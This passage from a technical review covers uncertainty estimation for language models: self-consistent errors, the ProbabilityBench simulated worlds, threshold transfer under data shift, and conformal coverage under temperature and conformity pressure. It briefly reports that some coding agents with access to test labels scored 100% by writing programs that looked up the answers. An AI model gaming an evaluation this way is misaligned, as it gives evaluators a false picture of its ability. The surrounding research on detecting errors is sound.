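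A model also can't detect an ambiguity if it lacks the facts behind it. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films has nothing to clarify. The paper's method has the model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and then answer each of those questions several times. An answer counts as available to the model if the model reliably gives it again. The number of available answers is used to help decide whether the model should answer, clarify or abstain. However, a wrong answer can also pass this test if the model repeats it every time.

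### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors directly. They call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 more samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all have the same meaning. They compared these errors with unstable ones on science and trivia questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

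| Estimator | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy measures variation among answers, so by definition it misses self-consistent errors. It can even fall below chance, because some right answers vary more than these errors do. The classifier does not measure variation, so its drop suggests that the activations themselves contain fewer signs of self-consistent errors. Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on the other did worse still, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79 on these errors.

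Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of all errors. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, unstable errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 on unstable errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, its AUROC over all errors would be 0.77 if 30% of them were self-consistent, but 0.59 if 70% were. This study tested models from 2024, so it does not show how large the share is in current frontier models.

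Comparing models partly addresses this problem. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, which is why adding a second model's activations improved the classifier. A larger second model helps partly because it has more knowledge, but even a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B on science questions from 0.825 to 0.845.

### Are these methods only clustering?

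The ICML 2026 paper *Position* uses these errors to argue that mainstream uncertainty methods share a limitation with clustering algorithms. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled items into groups and can measure how tight the groups are, but it can't establish whether they correspond to anything real. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly. Graph-based methods link similar answers and estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links.

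The argument is weaker for P(True). The paper's evidence is a plot in which the model's activations for high and low values of P(True) form separate regions. But a network's activations tend to separate by output on any task, so the plot doesn't show that P(True) works by clustering.

Another of the paper's results suggests that these methods measure different things. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5 32B, it compared the most uncertain 10% according to semantic entropy with the most uncertain 10% according to P(True). Only about 15% of each list appeared in the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This supports the paper's claim that the choice of method largely determines which answers a system flags.

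The best reply to the critique is that consistency still helps detect errors wherever they are unstable, as the AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in Tan and colleagues' study show. *Position* responds that a good average hides confident errors, which are the most dangerous. It proposes measuring how many errors a system catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This standard is very strict, since it would allow no false alarms in a test with 1,000 right answers. Many users would accept a few to catch more errors.

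Another objection is that a score should reflect what the model believes, even when the belief is false. The paper grants that such a score is useful for research but argues that it is no safeguard. This argument holds against treating agreement as proof that an answer is true. It is less convincing against treating disagreement as a warning, which can catch many unstable errors even though it misses the rest.

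The paper's critique does not apply to token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on labelled answers, and the paper recommends more use of labels. Labels help, but the classifiers in Tan and colleagues' study were trained on labels and still did worse on self-consistent errors.

### Exact probabilities from a simulated world

Real questions rarely come with a known probability for each answer. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, get exact ones by simulating small worlds. In one world companies may default on their debts, in another a journal or conference accepts or rejects papers, and in the third an AI worker may leak a secret letter through a file name. Each case is a full state *z* of the world, drawn from a known distribution, and a fixed rule decides the outcome. The model reads a memo *x* that reveals only part of the state.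 The exact probability of the outcome is

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{z \text{ fits } x,\ \text{outcome occurs}} P(z)}{\sum_{z \text{ fits } x} P(z)}$$

One credit memo describes a healthcare company in a contracting economy. It has strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and a moderate debt burden. Three customers account for 80.7% of its revenue, but it has considerable room to adjust its operations. In the benchmark's units, strong cash flow is worth 7. The contraction and the reliance on a few customers subtract 2.5, and the company's flexibility restores 1, which leaves 5.5. Refinancing adds nothing, and regular debt service costs 2. The company defaults if

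$$5.5 + B + R < 2 + D$$

The memo omits the cash buffer *B*, the principal due *D* and a random adjustment *R*. For a company with strong cash flow, *B* is 1, 3 or 5 with probabilities 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28, and *D* is 1, 3 or 6 with probabilities 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. *R* is usually 0, but −3 and 3 each have probability 0.03, and −1 and 1 each have probability 0.09.

| Cash buffer | Principal due | Probability of this pair | Chance of default | Contribution |
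|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1215 | 3% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.1125 | 97% | 0.109 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0675 | 12% | 0.008 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0700 | 3% | 0.002 |
| All other pairs | | 0.6285 | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.123, so the company has a 12.3% chance of default. Nearly all the risk comes from a small buffer combined with a large repayment. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric for anyone who has only the memo, because reading it more carefully would not reveal the hidden values. If a model predicts 30%, the KL divergence from the true probability is 0.088, which is the model's own error. The benchmark can therefore measure a model's error separately from the uncertainty in the case, which is not possible with ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

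### What the benchmark found

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models in an easier setting, where the credit memos hide the cash buffer but reveal the principal due. Eight were generative models and eight were decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. Each received 25 example memos with their outcomes, then gave probabilities for 900 new cases in each world. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on paper acceptance, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both cost much more than the decision models. Of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy, 10 came from decision models.

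More examples did not always help. On paper acceptance, going from no examples to 50 reduced the decision model Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than predicting the overall acceptance rate of 24% for every paper, which would give a divergence of about 0.36 based on the benchmark's published entropies.

Exact probabilities also let researchers check evaluation methods. Dai and colleagues tested a standard estimate of multicalibration error, the largest gap between predictions and outcomes within subgroups. The true probabilities have zero error, but the estimate computed from them was above zero at every sample size. In the paper-acceptance world, the method takes the largest gap across up to 540 combinations of group and confidence level, so it has the same upward bias in small samples as expected calibration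 error. A positive estimate for a real model is therefore weak evidence of unfair or faulty calibration unless it clearly exceeds what chance would produce.

The exact probabilities also showed that some accuracy scores were inflated. Some coding agents with access to the test labels scored 100% by writing programs that looked up the answers. The agents' average accuracy, when measured against the true probabilities instead, was below the highest anyone could expect from the memos.

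### Do simulated worlds tell us about real ones?

Simulation is easiest to justify for testing evaluation methods. If an estimator of calibration error is inaccurate in simulation, where the true error is known, there is little reason to trust it on hospital or bank data at the same sample size. Success in simulation is weaker evidence than failure, because real data may differ from the simulation in ways that make the estimator fail.

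The rankings of models transfer less readily. The rules are invented and the memos use fixed phrases, so a model must infer an artificial rule from a few examples. General knowledge about lending might even mislead it. A model could do well on ProbabilityBench and still estimate defaults poorly among real companies, where nobody knows all the hidden factors. Every question also has only two possible outcomes, and the models estimate the chance of an event instead of the chance that their own free-text answer is right. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a score can detect a false claim that a model repeats every time.

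## What happens to confidence scores when the data change?

A trained classifier, a recalibrated score and a cut-off all depend on past labelled examples. If new questions differ from those examples, the score may rank answers less well, its values may no longer match the actual accuracy, or the cut-off may no longer give the error rate it was chosen for. These failures need different fixes, and AUROC detects only the first.

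### Kinds of shift

Suppose the library's enquiry service chose its cut-off using English questions about famous novelists. Readers may later ask about a different topic, such as medicine, or ask harder questions, such as ones about forgotten novelists. The right answer to a question can change over time, as with "Who won the latest Nobel Prize in Literature?", which has a new answer every October. The service may also switch to a newer model, whose scores can have a different scale.

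Switching languages can shift confidence scores even if accuracy stays the same. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, studied six open models and found that token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, which they attribute to Arabic's complex word forms. A token-probability cut-off that suits English would therefore tend to flag too many Arabic answers.

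Wording matters too, because a model can give different answers to two versions of the same question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, split the variance of a model's answers *Y* to a question *x* into two parts, with *θ* for the wording:

$$\text{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{Var}(Y \mid x, \theta)] + \text{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, \theta])$$

The variance has two parts, the average variance within each wording and the variance between wordings. The second part would be zero if the model responded only to meaning. Drawing one answer to each of six paraphrases, instead of six answers to one wording, improved how well uncertainty scores ranked the answers on two sets of trivia questions.

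Researchers call new kinds of cases "out of distribution", but the term can refer to two distributions. The first is the text used to train the language model. Developers rarely disclose it, so outsiders can't tell whether a topic is new to the model. TriviaQA, for instance, has been public since 2017, and many models have probably seen its questions. The second distribution is the set of labelled examples used to train the classifier or choose the cut-off, which researchers know and can vary. Even so, AUROC may drop on new data either because the score fits the new questions badly or because the model's errors on them are harder to detect. Training a second classifier on the new data helps separate the two explanations.

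### A cut-off can fail while AUROC stays the same

Suppose a system answers ten old questions and ten new ones, and gets half of each set right. Each confidence score on the new questions is halfway between the corresponding score on the old questions and 1.

| | Scores of wrong answers | Scores of right answers | AUROC | Wrong answers below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 |
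| New questions | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 |

The ranking of the answers by confidence hasn't changed, so AUROC is the same. But a cut-off of 0.55, which caught 80% of the errors on the old questions, catches none on the new ones. Raising it to 0.78 would restore the old result, but the operator needs some labelled new answers to find that value.

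Calibration also got worse in this example, since average confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.81 while accuracy stayed at 0.50. But a cut-off can fail even when calibration is perfect. Suppose a calibrated system gives every answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6, and the operator accepts both. If 80% of answers score 0.9, then 16% of the accepted answers are wrong. If harder questions reduce that share to 20%, the error rate rises to 34%.

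### How well do thresholds transfer?

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured this problem for 19 estimators on Llama-3-8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o mini, which doesn't expose its activations. They chose thresholds using 500 labelled questions and tested them on 1,000 others, repeating each experiment five times. For every target *r\** from 0 to 1, they found the threshold that flagged that share of the wrong answers in the first set, then measured the share *r* that it flagged in the second. The average recall error is the mean gap:

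$$ARE = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r^* \in R} |r^* - r|$$

If a threshold meant to catch 80% of errors catches 55%, that target contributes 0.25. The worst possible average is 0.5, when the thresholds all flag everything or all flag nothing.

The table shows the error on TriviaQA for eight of the estimators. The thresholds came from TriviaQA itself, from NaturalQA (questions people typed into Google) or from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics).

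| Estimator | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: NaturalQA | Llama: GSM8K | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: NaturalQA | GPT-4o mini: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| MARS (weights tokens by importance) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
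| Degree matrix (similarity of samples) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| LARS (trained on token probabilities) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| SAPLMA (trained on activations) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | – | – | – |

For Llama, most thresholds worked well when they were set and tested on the same dataset. If 30% of its answers were wrong, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.03. Moving thresholds from Google questions to trivia had a limited effect, but moving them from mathematics to trivia raised the error for P(True) from 0.035 to 0.255. The reverse move produced a similar error of 0.260 on GSM8K. Only semantic entropy, MARS and two versions of a sample-similarity score called eccentricity stayed below 0.10 in every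 test.

For GPT-4o mini, some thresholds from other datasets did better than those from TriviaQA. A threshold from the same dataset should do at least as well on average, so this is probably noise, and differences of about 0.03 in the table mean little.

Bakman and colleagues trained LARS and SAPLMA on a mixture that included TriviaQA and GSM8K, but a threshold set on one dataset still failed on the other. This is worrying because neither kind of question was new to the classifiers. Varied training data may help a classifier rank answers without putting its scores for different tasks on the same scale.

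A score can have a low average recall error without being useful. Random numbers would do well on this measure, because a threshold that flags 80% of all answers also flags about 80% of the errors. The measure also doesn't count how many correct answers a threshold flags. A separate problem with stated confidence is that it takes so few values that most recall targets may have no matching threshold, even without a shift in the data.

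Both models date from 2024, and outsiders lack the access to repeat the full comparison on the strongest models of 2026. A newer test used a stricter rule, under which a system answers only if it can certify that its error rate will stay below a limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and applied them to the science questions of ARC Challenge. With these thresholds, the Qwen and Gemma models answered no questions. This avoided errors but made the systems useless, whereas the threshold in the ten-question example let every error through.

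The same study tested moving thresholds from Google questions to trivia. No strategy allowed any answers, and the study concluded that the two datasets are structurally incompatible. But one of the failed strategies used only labelled trivia questions, so it involved no transfer. The score or the strictness of the rule must therefore explain at least part of the failure.

### Typos, chat history and confident prompts

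Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts and measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which depends on how a score ranks the answers. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the prompt made little difference, except to a score based on attention. For GPT-4o mini on mathematics, earlier questions of the same kind improved the methods that use token probabilities. One or two mistyped characters did little harm to most methods.

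Telling the model to sound certain did more damage. Llama's prompt told it to be confident and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers ran an automated search over 15 rounds for a prompt that would make three of the estimators fail. The selected prompt began, "Confidently present every answer as if it were indisputably correct". It particularly hurt the methods based on token probabilities and affected comparisons of repeated answers less. Because only GPT-4o mini's prompt was optimised to cause failures, the results don't show which model is more vulnerable. They do suggest that a company could weaken its own error detection by instructing a chatbot to sound confident. The researchers did not test whether thresholds set under the ordinary prompt still worked.

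### Do trained classifiers transfer?

Kadavath and colleagues gave an early answer in 2022 with P(IK), a score that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. They trained Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model to produce this score, using either trivia alone or trivia and three other tasks. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Test task | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier score | Four-task training: AUROC | Four-task training: Brier score |
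|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its calibration did not transfer, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the classifier trained on all four tasks. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to everything. Broader training improved the ranking on GSM8K, but the classifier went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

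In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a similar boundary between recalling facts and solving problems in six newer open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations separately for trivia questions it later got right and those it got wrong, then used the direction between the two averages to score other questions. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on the word problems in GSM8K. Since the score worked on simple sums, mathematics as a subject can't fully explain the poor result on GSM8K. The score uses activations from before the model starts its answer, and success on a word problem may depend on steps the model has not yet taken.

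The study also compared this score with a classifier given only the text of the question. The text classifier did better on trivia for five of the six models but usually transferred worse. This suggests that activations contain information that is more useful after the data change than before.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on each of seven datasets, using Qwen2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear classifier scores an answer by how far its activations lie along one direction. Directions for similar factual tasks were close and transferred to each other, while those for biology and mathematics were nearly perpendicular to the rest and did not transfer. For Qwen, the similarity of two directions correlated at 0.59 with how well they transferred, which accounts for about a third of the variation.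 Training on every task except the one being tested did not fix the poor transfer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, with Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier trained on all the paper's domains at once worked well on each of them. This only seems to contradict the earlier result, because the classifier had trained on every domain it was tested on. One classifier can apparently cover many known tasks, which is useful to an operator who can list them in advance, but the finding doesn't establish that the classifier would work on a new one.

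Differences in difficulty can make classifiers transfer less well, even within one subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that classifiers of true and false statements transferred much less well when a task required a few more steps. Performance also fell for all six models when Alansari and colleagues moved classifiers between English and Arabic versions of the same 772 questions, though the size of the drop varied widely.

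### Are the classifiers learning shortcuts?

A classifier can do well on its own dataset by learning which kinds of question the language model tends to get wrong. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) demonstrated this on RAGTruth, whose tasks include turning structured data into text. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of those texts and in about half of its summaries and answers. Flagging all of the texts made from structured data and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 for ReDeEP, a leading detector at the time. When the researchers moved five detectors from RAGTruth to questions from another dataset, SQuAD, the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

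Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a classifier to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone could predict whether the word was accurate. They trained the classifiers on trivia, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on two other sets of factual questions. The new classifiers beat ordinary ones in five of six tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.74. The largest gain was for Gemma 2 2B on questions about obscure subjects, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65.

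However, the design doesn't fully remove the shortcut. If long answers are usually wrong, a non-linear classifier can learn that "True" after a long answer is probably inaccurate. The best classifiers in the study were non-linear, so some of their success could come from length. The ordinary classifiers also read activations at a different token, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

Non-linear classifiers may have an advantage over linear ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 with a non-linear classifier and 0.64 with a linear one for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort.

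### Learning from agreement instead of labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate confidence scores without correctness labels. Their method draws two responses to each of a few hundred questions and records whether the final answers agree. One pair is weak evidence about a single question, but if pairs whose first response scores about 0.8 agree 60% of the time, the method can replace 0.8 with 0.6. It makes these replacements by fitting a step function that never decreases as the original score rises. Once the function is fitted, each new question needs only one response.

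They applied this correction to token probabilities and to a score learned from activations, using nine open reasoning models of at most 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Nemotron and DeepSeek families. The table gives expected calibration error when the questions used for fitting differed from the test questions.

| Score | Different languages | Different mathematics dataset | Different question-answering dataset |
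|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 samples at test time | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score reduced the error from about 0.14 to 0.08 when the language changed. This shift was probably mild, because the PolyMath dataset contains the same problems translated into each language. When the mathematics dataset changed instead, the score reduced the error only from 0.101 to 0.095.

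Correcting token probabilities can increase their error if the correction is fitted on one dataset and applied to another. The correction cut the error from 0.102 to 0.045 when the fitting and test questions came from the same mathematics dataset, but the error was 0.140 when they came from different datasets. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

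Drawing 100 samples for each test question gave the lowest errors because it measures agreement among answers to that question and needs no fitting data, but it takes far more computation. The fitted method's mathematical guarantee covers only agreement, not correctness, and holds only when the fitting and test questions come from the same distribution. Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee normally depends on a similar assumption.

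### Which remedies help?

The most direct remedy is to label answers from the new setting, which shows both the new accuracy and the right threshold. The number of errors among the labelled answers matters more than the total. If 10% of answers are wrong, 500 labelled answers contain about 50 errors, and a threshold meant to catch 80% of errors has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 50 labelled answers, the standard error is about 18 points. Retraining a classifier may not take many more labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got solid results on trivia with 160 examples, and with 2,560 they matched the results from the full training set.

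Recalibration changes the values of confidence scores but not their order, apart from creating ties, so it can't fix a score that no longer ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that AUROC fell to about 0.5, the level of chance, on very difficult biomedical questions. An operator then needs a different score or a person to check the answers.

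If new labels are too expensive, unlabelled questions can help to reweight the old examples:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose literature made up 80% of the old questions and medicine 20%, and the new shares are reversed. Each old literature question then gets a weight of 0.25 and each medical one a weight of 4. This weighting works if scores mean the same thing within each topic as before. It can't help with a topic missing from the old questions.

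An operator can also use unlabelled questions by collecting pairs of responses to the new questions and refitting the correction based on whether the responses in each pair agree. With matching data, the learned score of Zollo and colleagues had an average calibration error of 0.083 using agreement and 0.051 using correctness labels. The method will still give high confidence to errors that a model repeats. Training a model to state its confidence more accurately can also help outside its training data, but *CALIBER* (2026) found that calibration there remains difficult.

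A system could also detect the shift and stop using its old threshold. Large changes of task are easy to detect. Dubanowska and colleagues could identify RAGTruth's structured-data task perfectly from the model's activations. But the poor results of density-based estimators suggest that models don't necessarily get unusual questions wrong. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) had more success on reasoning tasks in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, where they adapted shift-detection methods from image classification to the model's choice of each token. For most systems, shift detection is better used to decide when to label some new answers than to judge any one of them.

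Comparing new questions with old ones can't show that the right answer to a question has changed. If a library's model still names last year's Nobel laureate as the latest, its confidence score may be the same as when that answer was right. To catch such errors, the library would have to keep checking a sample of recent answers against current sources.

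## Do statistical coverage guarantees hold in deployment?

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee is a theorem that holds for any model, however poor, but it assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold for including an answer. Recent tests show that even changing the temperature setting can push coverage far below the target.

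### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs questions with known answers that were not used to train the model. Suppose an operator has 99 of them, all multiple choice. The operator runs the model on each question and gives the correct option a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to it. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that is 0.90, the system answers each new question with every option that scores 0.90 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.10.

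With *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

If *k* is larger than *n*, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every option. A finite threshold at 99% coverage therefore requires at least 99 labelled cases.

The rule works because, if nothing distinguishes a new question from the 99 old ones, its true answer's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The new score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no higher than the threshold.

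The argument requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Random draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model, so a poor model has the same coverage as a good one, but with larger prediction sets.

### An average over cases

The 90% coverage is an average over new questions and possible calibration sets. The long-run coverage of any one threshold varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration cases and 1 point for 1,000.

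A larger problem is that the guarantees average over all questions, so coverage can be much lower on some topics. If 80% of a library's questions concern literature and 20% medicine, coverage of 97.5% on literature and 60% on medicine meets a 90% target. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. They restate an earlier proof that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for each individual case only if its prediction intervals are infinitely wide on average.

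A weaker guarantee would be 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if the 0.5% of cases that are missed all fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, so the guarantee requires very wide intervals.

An operator who can identify the groups in advance can set a separate threshold for each, given enough labelled cases in every group. Another option is to adapt the threshold to the prompt. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this kept the average guarantee and made coverage more even across different kinds of prompt. The more even coverage is an experimental result, not a guarantee for each prompt.

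### The same model under different settings

Most tests of conformal prediction on language models use the same inference settings for calibration and evaluation. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured the effect of changing the settings between the two. It tested eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets under 12 settings, combining four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) with three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits), which operators often reduce to save memory. The questions and the trained model stayed the same throughout.

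The table shows average coverage across the models when the deployed system used 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 0.90. The second column uses a threshold from the same setting, the third averages over thresholds from the 11 other settings, and the last uses the worst of those for each model. The MobileActions averages are calculated from the results for individual models.

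| Dataset | Matching threshold | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

A small example shows how temperature alone can do this. A model computes a number called a logit, *z*, for each option and converts the logits to probabilities at temperature *T*:

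$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and that the third is the true answer.

| Option | Logit | Probability at temperature 2 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Second | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Third (true) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The true option's score is 0.81 at temperature 2 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5. A threshold of 0.90 keeps it in the first case and drops it in the second, although the model ranks the options identically. The smaller set looks more informative, too. On MMLU-Pro, the average set shrank from 7.1 options with a matching threshold to 4.0 with the others, out of about 9.5 options per question. (Even the valid guarantee told a user little there, since it ruled out only two or three options.)

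Coverage can also rise. If the first option were the correct one, lowering the temperature would reduce its score from 0.49 to 0.13, and the old threshold would be looser than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser don't offer a theory of which way coverage will move, but the example suggests one. If a model often ranks the truth low, those cases determine the threshold, and lowering the temperature raises their scores, so coverage should fall. If the model puts the truth first on well over 90% of questions, its right answers determine the threshold, and lowering the temperature reduces their scores, so coverage should rise. This fits the result for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, where coverage rose from 0.908 to 0.946 under mismatched thresholds.

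The study concludes that a difference in either temperature or precision alone can cause the problem. Its averages don't establish this, because the calibration setting could differ from the deployed one in both. Nine of the 11 mismatched settings had a different temperature, so temperature probably accounts for most of the loss.

If so, an operator who knows the settings can avoid much of the problem. For single-token answers, raising the probabilities at temperature 0.5 to the power 0.25 and rescaling them recovers the probabilities at temperature 2. The operator could also compute scores at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to write its replies. Neither remedy helps when a provider changes the settings without notice, and rounding to fewer bits has no simple correction. All eight models were small, and researchers can't easily repeat the test on the strongest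 commercial models because most of them don't return the necessary probabilities.

### Social pressure in the conversation

The rest of the conversation can also change a model's scores. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then gave the models the same kinds of question with added messages, supposedly from other models, that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, and with a 95% target it fell to about 86%.

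When the other messages disagreed with one another or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%, so the presence of other speakers did not by itself cause the low coverage. The test used a very loose threshold that kept any option with a probability above about 0.0004. Under pressure, the models therefore gave the true answer a lower probability than that on roughly a quarter of the questions.

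Under pressure, coverage for a combined predictor that averaged the four models' probabilities fell to 76% overall, but it fell from 87% to 47% on the tenth of questions where the predictor's confidence in the correct answer had been just high enough to clear the threshold. Although such borderline cases are naturally the easiest to lose, the threshold worked for them without pressure, when coverage was 87%.

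With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 8B at 72% and Mistral 7B at 74%. Coverage for the larger Qwen2.5-32B still fell to 63%. The study did not test any of the strongest models of 2026.

### Reweighting for a known shift

Reweighting old questions to match a new mix of topics can also preserve a conformal guarantee, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) showed, provided that the model scores each question as before. With *r* for a question's weight, each old score counts for a share of

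$$\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j + r_{\text{new}}}$$

The remaining share belongs to the new question, whose true score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the score at which the running total of the shares, starting from the smallest score, reaches 90%.

Reweighting makes the threshold less stable. In the earlier example of literature and medicine, with weights of 0.25 and 4, 100 calibration questions carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. If a new question's weight is more than 10% of the total weight, including its own, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

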